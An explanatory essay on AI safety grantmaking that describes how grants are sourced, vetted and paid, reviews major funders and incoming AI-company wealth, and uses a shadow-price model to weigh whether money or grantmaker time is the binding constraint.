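# Grantmaker capacity as the limit on AI safety funding

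## How AI safety grants are made, and by whom

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some of this work happens inside AI companies and government institutes. Much of the rest happens at independent research groups, policy organizations and training programs for newcomers, which rely largely on philanthropic grants. A grant is money that a donor gives for a stated purpose without expecting a financial return. The people who find, investigate and recommend these grants are called grantmakers or, at many foundations and government agencies, program officers.

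Several AI safety funders now say they are limited more by staff time than by money. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, named staff time as the main obstacle to doing more. Others in the field think that money is still short, that capable founders and good judgement are scarcer than either money or staff time, or that funders' own rules create the backlog of applications. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how grantmakers spend their working week.

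### From first contact to payment

Suppose a researcher wants $400,000 to hire two engineers for a year and test ways of monitoring AI agents. The first step is sourcing, which is how she and the funder find each other. She may fill in a form on the funder's website, get an introduction from a past grantee, or answer a request for proposals, which is a public call describing the work a funder wants to support. A grantmaker then screens the proposal, checking whether the work falls within the funder's remit and could plausibly clear the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant.

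If a proposal could merit a grant, the grantmaker reads the plan closely, interviews the researcher, calls people who have worked with her and goes through the budget. The grantmaker also has to judge some questions that documents can't answer. Another funder might pay for the project anyway, in which case the grant would achieve less than it seems to. The project might also do damage, for instance by publishing a technique that helps attackers. Finally, the grantmaker has to judge whether the researcher can run a team, which a good research record does not prove.

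An investigation can also change the proposal. The grantmaker might ask for a budget that expands one part of the work and drops another, make the second half of the grant conditional on a milestone, or suggest that the researcher hire a manager.

The grantmaker then writes a memo that recommends an amount and gives the reasons and the doubts. The memo goes to someone with authority to approve grants, who usually knows much less about the subject. A project that seems clearly worth funding to a specialist after months in a sub-field can seem ordinary to an executive with a dozen other responsibilities, so the grantmaker has to argue for it. The number of people who must agree varies by funder. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator.

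Lawyers and grants staff then handle the legal checks. In the United States, they confirm that the recipient is a tax-exempt charity. If a private foundation instead wants to pay a company, or a foreign group without an equivalent status, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means making an inquiry before the grant, signing an agreement that limits the use of the money, collecting reports from the recipient and reporting to the tax authority. Private foundations also may not earmark grants for lobbying. A researcher without an organization often uses a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant and keeps the accounts for her.

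Once both sides have signed, the funder pays in a lump sum or in installments. The funder and the investigator may belong to different organizations, since many grantmakers advise donors who hold the money themselves. During the grant, the grantmaker holds calls with the grantee, reviews progress reports, helps with hiring or strategy, and eventually decides whether to give more.

The process can go quickly when the funder is already convinced. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

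### Passive, active and renewal grants

The researcher in this example approached the funder. Evaluating proposals that applicants send in is called passive grantmaking, and it is what most outsiders picture. In active grantmaking, the funder identifies a gap in the field, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to run it. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, an active grantmaking program, in 2026 to find and fund would-be founders of ambitious AI safety projects. A renewal is a further grant to an organization the funder already supports.

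Active grantmaking almost certainly takes the most staff time per dollar. Before the ordinary investigation, the grantmaker has to learn who works on what, decide which gap matters most, draft a plan and approach possible founders, some of whom will say no after weeks of talks. Many of these efforts produce no grant. Those that succeed often start small, because a new organization has few staff and no record. When a funder renews a grant, it already knows the team and its past results, and the sum has often grown. For example, Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double the support of the previous four years.

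Small grants can require far more staff time per dollar than large ones. If a first grant of $250,000 and the Epoch renewal each took 80 hours of staff time (an illustrative figure), the first grant would require 320 hours per million dollars and the renewal a little over one.

This ranking is based on the steps each kind of grant involves, not on timesheets, and one very large grant can change the order. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Even if staff spent a long time on that grant, they must have spent few hours per dollar. The categories also overlap in practice. Coefficient's grantmakers now encourage strong existing grantees to ask for more, including larger budgets for computing power and salaries, and a renewal that starts this way involves a good deal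 of active work.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the main example of a large staffed foundation. Its full-time specialists investigate grants, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Longview Philanthropy chiefly advises wealthy donors, who decide which of its staff's recommendations to fund, though it also runs funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, makes grants in rounds. Part-time evaluators state how they value each applicant, and the funders choose how far to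 follow each evaluator. Among small-grant funds, the Long-Term Future Fund typically gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and Manifund runs a platform on which selected people can make grants from a budget largely on their own judgement.

Foundations with ties to AI companies are the newest kind of grantmaker, and potentially the richest. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. Its board chair, Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in early 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The money covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programs and "AI resilience". The safety of AI models is one of three initial areas within AI resilience, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children, so the $1 billion is not all for AI safety.

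Among these funders, Coefficient Giving has published the clearest record of growth. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity, to which it committed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the part of 2026 that the post covers.

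These figures are commitments, which can take years to pay out. The Epoch grant runs for three years, and a grant of more than $70 million to the technical research lab Redwood Research runs for two. If Coefficient counts such grants in full in the year it approves them, as its wording suggests, the field's annual spending is growing more slowly than its commitments. A few large grants can also change the total substantially. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient's catastrophic-risk teams have ever made date from 2026.

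### The money still to come

Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have promised much of their stock to charity, and a nonprofit already owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Investors value each company at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so a small percentage of this wealth would match what the largest AI safety funder now gives in a year.

Most of this money was still unavailable in early December 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November and began trading on November 19, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates Anthropic's charitable promises into three channels. Anthropic has already moved 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which has set no timetable for distributing the money.

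Anthropic employees are the second channel. About half of them take part in a donation program in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each share an employee pledges. *TechCrunch* put the pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. Most holders, though, may not sell for up to 180 days after the listing. This lockup could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. KSL reported that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

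Anthropic's seven founders have the longest lockup, which can last a full year, though a portion of their shares is eligible for release at around 180 days. They have pledged 80 percent of their personal holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes noted that Anthropic, in its filing with the securities regulator, called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

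All these values change with the stock price. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion a few days later. One percent of the lower figure is $1.4 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL.

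OpenAI has not listed its shares, though its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought the company would be ready to do so in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Employees have still been able to sell stock. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors, with a cap of $30 million a person, and some put remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. A second sale, of about $7 billion, followed in 2026, according to the Greek business site insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*.

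A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that lets a donor take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so donated shares can count as given for years before any working charity receives any money. A donor who has nobody to advise them on good recipients has little reason to hurry.

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, according to a *New York Times* report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It would be unfair to judge the foundation's 2025 giving against its year-end assets, because it began the year with about $14 million on hand and OpenAI completed its restructuring only in October. Over eight months of 2026, the foundation approved $1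 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

No one knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are seeking money from the same donors, and Anthropic's own early gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The field has also lost promised funding before. The FTX Future Fund, which spent the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed with his exchange in November 2022 and left grantees without money they had planned on.

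Even when donors are free to give their wealth away, someone has to decide where it goes. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, said in the story that KSL carried that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that his organization might grow a lot in response to the coming money, but he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". That would leave much of the work of finding and vetting projects to grantmakers elsewhere, some of whom have not been hired yet.

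## How to tell whether money or grantmaker time is the limit

A funder that wants to do more good next year could raise more money or hire more grantmakers. The better choice depends on what it would do with one more dollar and with one more hour of a grantmaker's time. A resource is binding if a little more of it would increase the good the funder does, and slack otherwise. A resource's shadow price is the extra good from one more unit of it, which is zero if the resource is slack.

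The software company AIMMS (2018) illustrates this with a factory that makes two kinds of potato chips. At the most profitable mix, the factory uses all its frying and packing time but only 315 of its 345 minutes of slicing time. One more minute of packing raises the $190 profit by 33 cents, one more minute of frying raises it by 17 cents, and one more minute of slicing adds nothing. Frying and packing time both limit profit, and a funder can likewise be short of both money and grantmaker time.

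### A rule for choosing grants

Suppose a funder has B dollars and H hours of grantmaker time for the year. Each possible grant has a value v, costs d dollars and takes h hours. The funder wants the set of grants with the highest total value, but it cannot spend more than B dollars or H hours.

Put a price λ on each dollar and a price μ on each hour, neither below zero. A grant's surplus is its value minus the price of what it uses, or v − λd − μh. The total value of any set of grants is then the sum of their surpluses, plus λ times the dollars spent, plus μ times the hours spent. An affordable set spends at most B dollars and H hours, so its value is at most λB + μH plus the sum of its surpluses. That sum is largest when the set contains every grant with a positive surplus and none with a negative one. A set reaches this ceiling, and no affordable set can beat it, if it uses up every resource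 that has a price above zero and follows one rule:

Fund the grant if v > λd + μh, and refuse it if v is lower.

The prices that make this work are the shadow prices of money and time, which always exist if the funder can pay for part of a grant that falls exactly at the cutoff. *Online Linear Programming* (Li and Ye, 2019) gives the same rule for any number of limited resources, so one could also split H into, say, junior and senior staff hours.

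When money is the only limit, μ is zero and the rule becomes v/d > λ, an ordinary funding bar in value per dollar. When time is the only limit, λ is zero and the funder should rank grants by value per hour, whatever they cost. *An Economic Interpretation of the Dual Problem and the Simplex Method* (2021), a McGraw-Hill textbook supplement, calls a resource in money's position here a "free good". When both are limits, a grant must produce value of at least λ + μh/d per dollar. This bar is higher for grants that need more hours per dollar, so very small grants may not be worth reviewing.

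Grantmakers also spend time on proposals they reject. If a grantmaker funds a share q of the proposals she investigates, and each investigation takes h hours, then each grant takes an average of h/q hours, or 4h if she funds one proposal in four. The test before she starts an investigation is therefore v > λd + μh/q. Once she has finished, she can't recover those hours, so only the remaining work should count against the grant.

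These hours displace little other work when reviewers have time to spare. *EA is vetting-constrained* is a 2019 post on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. In the comments, a manager of the EA Meta Fund described a round in which the fund supported roughly 25 percent of applicants. The manager rejected about half early, and investigating the remaining borderline quarter often just confirmed the first impression. The fund had received fewer applications than it expected, so those investigations displaced no other work.

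Most funders also have to decide before they have seen the whole year's proposals. Li and Ye study this case, with requests arriving one at a time, drawn at random from a distribution the decision maker doesn't know. Their method estimates the prices from past requests and adjusts them for what earlier decisions have used up. Under some technical conditions, the amount by which it falls short of perfect hindsight grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of requests. For typical methods without this adjustment, the guaranteed limit on that shortfall grows with the square root. A grantmaking team could do something similar by becoming pickier about what it investigates when it uses up hours faster than planned, and less picky when it uses them more slowly.

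### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Ten grantmakers each have 1,500 hours a year for grants, 15,000 in total. They can make up to 15 large grants, each costing $5 million, taking 100 hours and producing 5 units of value. They can also make any number of small grants, each costing $0.1 million, taking 40 hours and producing 0.3 units. The hours include time spent on proposals that fail, so the 40 hours for a small grant might cover four ten-hour investigations, three of which end in a refusal.

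Small grants produce 3 units per million dollars and large ones produce 1, so a funder with little money should make only small grants. It can make 375 of them, at a cost of $37.5 million, before its grantmakers run out of hours. With a budget below that, another million dollars adds 3 units and another grantmaker adds nothing.

Beyond $37.5 million, the funder can use extra money only by replacing small grants with large ones. A large grant takes as many hours as 2.5 small ones, so the swap gains 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 units and costs 5 − 0.25 = $4.75 million more. Another million dollars therefore adds 4.25/4.75, or about 0.89 units. Both kinds of grant are now only just worth funding, so the value of a small grant equals the value of the money and hours it uses. If μ is the value of an hour, then 0.3 = 0.89 × 0.1 + 40μ, which makes an hour worth about 0.0053 units and a grantmaker-year about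 7.9. At 0.89 units per million dollars, a grantmaker-year is worth about $8.8 million of extra budget.

The swaps end at $108.75 million, when the funder has made all 15 large grants and spent the remaining 13,500 hours on small ones. Beyond that point, more money adds nothing, while each additional 40 hours of grantmaker time allows another small grant.

| Annual budget | What binds | Value of another $1 million | Value of a grantmaker-year |
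|---|---|---|---|
| Below $37.5 million | Money | 3 units | 0 |
| $37.5 million to $108.75 million | Both | About 0.89 units | About 7.9 units |
| Above $108.75 million | Time | 0 | 11.25 units |

With $100 million, the best total is about 168 units, from roughly 13 large grants and 342 small ones. Doubling the budget to $200 million adds only about 8 units. Keeping the budget at $100 million and adding an eleventh grantmaker would add very slightly more.

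These prices hold only over a limited range. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* explains that the best total never falls as a resource grows, but rises in straight segments, each less steep than the last. At a corner between two segments, adding some of the resource raises the total by less than removing the same amount lowers it. For example, a funder with exactly $108.75 million gains nothing from another million but loses 0.89 units if its budget falls by a million. Near a corner, an extra grantmaker can also be worth less than the table shows, because 1,500 more hours may push the funder into a range where money matters more.

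According to AIMMS, shadow prices are valid only if one thing changes at a time. This matters for AI safety funders because they expect their budgets and staffs to grow together. Starting from $100 million and ten grantmakers, doubling the budget alone adds 8 units and doubling the staff alone adds 79. Doubling both adds 120, more than the sum of the two, because the extra staff can put the extra money to use.

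### Signs that money or time is short

Outsiders can't observe λ and μ, but a shortage of money and a shortage of time show up differently in how a funder behaves.

| What to look at | If money is the limit | If grantmaker time is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at the end of the year | The funder has spent it | Money remains while good projects wait |
| Queue | Projects wait for money after a favorable review | Proposals wait for someone to review them |
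| Refusals | The funder turns down projects it has reviewed and likes | The funder turns down promising proposals unread |
| Funding bar | The bar per dollar rises when donations fall and drops when they grow | New money barely changes what the funder supports, and it closes calls that take many hours |
| Price of one more hire | The funder would give up little of its budget | The funder would give up a great deal |

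A funder short of both will show a mixture.

An unspent budget is weaker evidence of a grantmaker shortage than it may seem, because a funder whose reviewers have spare time might still save money for better projects it expects next year. But Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars "will just sit in an account for another year".

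Waiting times are hard to interpret without a point of comparison. In a discussion of the *EA meta funding landscape report*, an experienced fundraiser guessed that traditional nonprofit funders take three to six months on average to respond, so a two-month wait is weak evidence that grantmakers are short of time. The stage at which a proposal is waiting is better evidence than the length of the wait.

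The best evidence that grantmaker time is the limit would be good proposals that a funder refused without reading. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, wrote that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals that were "plausibly" above the bar rejected outright or left in the queue too long, mostly for lack of staff. "Plausibly" is hard to avoid, since nobody knows how good an unread proposal is. *EA is vetting-constrained* contrasts a "high standards" hypothesis, that new projects are not good enough, with a "vetting bottleneck" hypothesis, that funders lack the time to find out. Both would explain a refusal, so an applicant can't tell from one whether the proposal was good enough. A funder could test the hypotheses by fully investigating a random sample of its refused proposals and counting how many clear the bar.

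Another test is whether strong organizations still lack money. A funder limited only by time should first fund groups it already knows well, because those grants take few hours per dollar. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made roughly this point, naming five established groups that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser replied that such gaps can persist for several reasons. Coefficient may have funded the group recently and lack the time to check new claims about what it could spend, or a larger renewal may be waiting for an investigator. Both reasons fit a time limit. He also wrote that a group might have net-positive uses for money that fall below Coefficient's bar for return on investment. Such a bar makes sense only if Coefficient sees a better use for those dollars, perhaps in a later year. His remaining reason, that some groups want a wider range of funders,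 fits neither limit. He gave no figures for how often each reason applies, but on his account Coefficient looks more like the middle row of the worked example than the bottom one, with time scarce and money still worth something.

Funders can also face different limits in the same year. A 2023 post, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, relayed a report that the Long-Term Future Fund did not have enough money for all the grants it wanted to make, which is the clearest sign of a money limit. When one funder has spare money and another has already reviewed projects it can't fund, moving money from the first to the second does good and takes almost no grantmaker time.

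The closest way to measure μ/λ, the price of time in dollars, is to ask funders what they would trade for another hire. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a similar survey, which asked leaders of EA organizations how much money they would have needed to be indifferent to losing a typical recent hire. For a three-year period, the median answer for a junior hire was $250,000, about a third of respondents said more than $500,000, and some said more than $10 million for a senior hire. These answers are about hires who had already worked out, so they leave out the staff time it takes to find and train the next one.

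A huge answer can also mean that extra money is nearly worthless to the respondent. With $200 million, the funder in the example would give up about $100 million for an eleventh grantmaker who would add only 11 units to a total of 176, because most of that $100 million was doing nothing. It therefore helps to ask separately how fast the value of extra money falls. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked organizations how large a one-year grant they could take before their marginal spending became less than half as cost-effective. In the example, a funder with $30 million would answer $7.5 million.

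Dollars moved per grantmaker, a figure funders often quote when recruiting, is a weaker indicator of scarcity. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year. In the example, ten grantmakers with $100 million move $10 million each. An eleventh would move no additional money, because the budget is already spent, but would add value by replacing about one large grant with some 40 better-value small ones. With a budget of $20 million, each of the ten moves $2 million, and an eleventh would add no value.

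### What the two-limit model leaves out

In the model, the value of a grant is known once a grantmaker has spent a fixed number of hours on it. In practice, more hours give a better estimate, and the funder chooses how many to spend. It could halve the time spent on each review and make more grants with more mistakes, so a shortage of time partly depends on how sure the funder wants to be. The hours needed per grant can also grow as a funder works through the easy cases. A Coefficient grantmaker commented on the 2019 post that the organization had already picked some of the "low-hanging fruit", and that further grants took more effort to vet, advise, refocus or find.

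Some grants do harm, so v can be negative. A funder with idle money therefore shouldn't approve proposals it has no time to read, even though an extra dollar costs it nothing in the model. Reviewing a proposal is valuable if it prevents a harmful grant.

Small grants also teach funders which people and projects deserve more. Hazell quotes Coefficient's Alexander Berger on MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows. A model that covers a single year counts only the small grant's first-year value and treats the later, larger grant as unrelated, so it undervalues the hours grantmakers spend on small, uncertain projects.

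Finally, both the supply of projects and the budget can depend on H. Muehlhauser argues that grantmakers can find new founders by spending time searching for them. In the example, if $200 million is available and the eleventh grantmaker spends the year creating three new large projects, those projects would be worth 15 units, compared with 11.25 for another year of small grants. Hazell argues that donors give more readily when skilled people are available to find and vet projects. If so, a new hire also brings in money. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than grants, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and hiring, and some of that work may lead to new projects and donors.

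## The case that grantmaker time is the limit

Luke Muehlhauser made the boldest version of this case in May 2026, while Coefficient Giving was hiring. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that only a tiny number of people can find and vet projects for them. Coefficient expected about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. It was also advising dozens of other funders, some of which could give billions. Muehlhauser expected a new hire to move at least $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the hire, that money would usually wait another year.

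These figures matter only if the hire is hard to replace. If Coefficient could hire an equally good runner-up instead, the person who took the job would add very little. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned, so when a strong candidate declines, Coefficient often ends up with one fewer grantmaker.

Delays in funding also do harm, even if the money eventually goes to the same projects. Coefficient Giving argued in its September update that organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Even after Coefficient Giving sped up its process, its main shortage was still staff time.

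### What another grantmaker would do

Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He writes calls for research, pitches safety topics to promising researchers and steers applicants toward more ambitious plans. When his team was hiring in late 2025, he gave this as his answer to the common objection that excellent projects get funded anyway, so an extra grantmaker affects only the borderline ones.

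Mendel's best example began when Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to buy computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and, after several conversations, gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. They started a company called Theorem, which the startup accelerator Y Combinator accepted and investors then backed. Both founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel chose this case himself, and a single success doesn't show how often such grants succeed. Still, even a perfect review of the original application would have led only to a $10,000 experiment.

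New grantmakers can also help a team make grants in subjects that nobody else on it knows well. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. On Coefficient's governance team, Julian Hazell noticed a surprising number of important areas that few people there had looked at closely, even after a decade of grantmaking. He found that a week or so of shallow investigation could turn up exciting opportunities. If that is typical, a new hire's first hours in a neglected area may be worth much more than an average hour of grantmaking.

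Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was puzzled that the shortage existed, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, nearly all of that fund's grants respond to applications, while most of the staff time he hoped to gain would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking. He thought the field needed dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, better technology for verifying agreements and more specialized auditors. On his account, grantmakers most lack time to create grants, so reading applications faster would help less.

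Besides the applications that went unreviewed, Hazell kept seeing ideas for new projects that nobody had time to explore. He thought that money or ideas might one day become the limit, but that the field was far from that point.

Hazell gave no example to support his claim that more grantmakers would also bring in more money from donors, but Coefficient seems to be acting on the idea. According to Manifund, Coefficient announced on October 30, 2026 that Joe Huston would lead its partnerships team and oversee the expansion of its advice to major philanthropists.

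### The claim since 2019

People in effective altruism were complaining about this shortage well before the current growth in AI safety funding. *EA is vetting-constrained* appeared anonymously in March 2019, and Agarwalla (2020) later credited it to Toon Alfrink in *Collection of constraints in EA*. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organizations could use the movement's spare money to employ its spare talent, and said he knew at least five founders of such organizations.

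His evidence was a handful of cases. One funder interviewed a startup and rejected it, explaining that the funder lacked the expertise to judge such projects and so relied more on references. Another startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

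The grantmakers who replied to Alfrink disagreed about the cause. One from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, thought "vetting" was roughly right but too narrow, because many applicants had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, structure the project or find a team. The manager of the EA Meta Fund thought the fund's field was short of mentoring and active outreach. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round. Another commenter thought the tightest limit was the time of the senior experts grantmakers consult, so adding grantmakers would help less than people expected.

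Two of these replies come close to Mendel's later argument, since much of his work is outreach and reshaping projects. They also show how loosely people use the word "bottleneck", because the Meta Fund could have been short of outreach staff while its reviewers had time to spare.

By 2023 people were making this claim about AI safety specifically. A participant in an online discussion that year reported that Open Philanthropy staff, when asked at a conference, had said they could not hand out money fast enough because they lacked qualified AI safety grantmakers. Ajeya Cotra made a similar point publicly in *New roles on my team* (2023). She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants the year before, and thought that with more capacity the total could "pretty readily double or more." She was the only person there working mainly on technical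 research grants, and she had put off open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications.

In a hiring notice from the same period, Open Philanthropy tried to put the value of grantmaking in dollars. It asked readers to imagine a $200,000 grant that looks about as good as the funder's last dollar but would achieve roughly nothing. An investigator who finds this out and stops the grant has done as much good as someone who donates another $200,000. Open Philanthropy thought its grantmakers had probably done better in these terms than most people who take well-paid jobs to donate to the same causes, though it had done no quantitative analysis. The example is sound, but it doesn't show that grantmakers' time was scarcer than money, because saving $200,000 is most valuable to a funder that is short of money.

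Later figures allow a rough check on Cotra's forecast. Mendel put the technical team's grants at $40 million in 2024, 1.6 times Cotra's figure, and at more than $140 million in 2025, more than five times her figure. He wrote that the team's headcount and grants had both roughly tripled over the past year, while the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. After that growth, the team had three grant investigators, or about $47 million in grants for each, so Muehlhauser's $30 million looks reasonable as an average.

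This is probably the best quantitative evidence that grantmaker time is the limit. If the old budget had been the only constraint, more staff would have chosen better grants without raising the total. But Coefficient controls both its hiring and its budgets, and it may have raised both because it saw AI as more urgent than before. Both would then have grown whether staff or money had been the limit. The claim that quality held up is also the team's judgment of its own grants.

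### How well the evidence fits

Most of these sources had a reason to make the shortage sound severe. Muehlhauser, Mendel and Cotra were all recruiting when they wrote, and Coefficient's September update invites readers to register interest in future jobs. Hazell had just left Coefficient, but he was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation, and he urged readers to consider grantmaking careers. They may still be right, since a funder with idle reviewers would be unlikely to recruit, but they had an incentive to quote large sums per hire and to say little about how much of that money would have been granted anyway.

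Alexander's experience with his own grants program is useful partly because he was not recruiting. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he reported 654 applications and 42 grants, or about 6 percent. He told the unsuccessful applicants that many had great ideas he couldn't fund, sometimes because his team couldn't evaluate an idea in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting it, sometimes because of complicated conflicts of interest, and sometimes because there wasn't enough money. He did not say how many applications fell into each group. The round also covered far more than AI, with grants for corn genetics, asteroid detection and kidney donation. It shows that a small funder can run short of both review time and money in the same round.

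Alfrink had a different interest from the recruiters. He stayed anonymous at first because he was associated with projects that might need money from the funders he was criticizing. His cases also call for some caution, because founders may find it easier to believe that a funder was too busy than that their project was weak.

None of these people counted the good proposals that funders missed because nobody reviewed them. The closest thing to a count is a comment that Peter Favaloro made, no later than early 2025, while setting up a new technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy. He agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back technical AI safety grants too much over the previous year or two. But when he and his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found.

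That counts against the view that many excellent proposals are waiting for someone to read them. It is less of a problem for Muehlhauser's argument, because active grantmaking is meant for a field where few good projects are ready to start. Favaloro's remark also came before the large budgets of 2026, and he gave no figures. It is a single recollection, but the admission is more credible because he made it while planning to hire more grantmakers.

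The evidence on idle money is mixed as well. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit by September at least matches what Muehlhauser had expected in May from Good Ventures, although the two figures may not cover the same teams. Coefficient reached this pace partly by shortening investigations and making larger grants. In June, Hazell said it seemed to him that AI safety funders in general were demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. A small staff can therefore move much more money when it has to. Muehlhauser's warning may still hold for the other donors Coefficient advises, whose unspent money outsiders can't see.

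Coefficient's choices are better evidence than its job advertisements, because it had to give something up to make them. It closed a call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, even as its budget was growing. It also accepted less thorough investigations. A funder short only of money would have little reason to do either, since more applications and closer scrutiny would help it spend a fixed budget well. Coefficient was therefore very likely short of staff time in 2026, though this doesn't show that money had stopped mattering. It expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to prioritize its most important bets, and it has not explained whether this mainly saves money or staff time.

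Even if grantmakers are short of time, adding more of them may not be the answer. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that the need for grantmakers depends on whether money and strong applicants are plentiful or scarce. With plenty of both, funders might need few grantmakers, because they could approve most applications, though they would still have to catch harmful projects. With little money and many strong applicants, they would need some grantmakers to choose well. With little of either, grantmakers might do better to raise funds or do direct work. The commenter thought that there was in fact plenty of money and few obviously strong applicants. In that case, the value of another grantmaker depends mostly on whether active grantmaking works, and the commenter suspected that active grantmaking was very hard. Marcus Abramovitch suggested in the same discussion that if money was plentiful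 and projects were scarce, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to do the work themselves.

Muehlhauser wrote that active grantmaking had been a strong success so far, largely because his team had found capable founders outside its own networks. He didn't name the founders or say how many attempts had failed. Hazell said many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to publish, and advised readers who doubted the case to ask grantmakers privately for more examples.

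## The case that money is still the limit

For several years, grantmakers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, told the researcher John Wentworth that they had money left over and too few people and projects to fund. In the summer of 2023, he wrote that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that the new program Lightspeed Grants had far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which was funding his work, was also short of money.

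Wentworth suggested that applicants might do better by asking for less, although grantmakers had long told him that most people asked for too little. He also thought grants for training and recruiting newcomers now made much less sense. He was not a grantmaker and was passing on casual conversations. He didn't know whether the funding shortage would last, and guessed that researchers might have moved into the field faster than donors. The collapse of FTX probably made the shortage worse. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects while FTX money was available, so more applicants were then competing for the remaining money.

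### What one fund could not pay for

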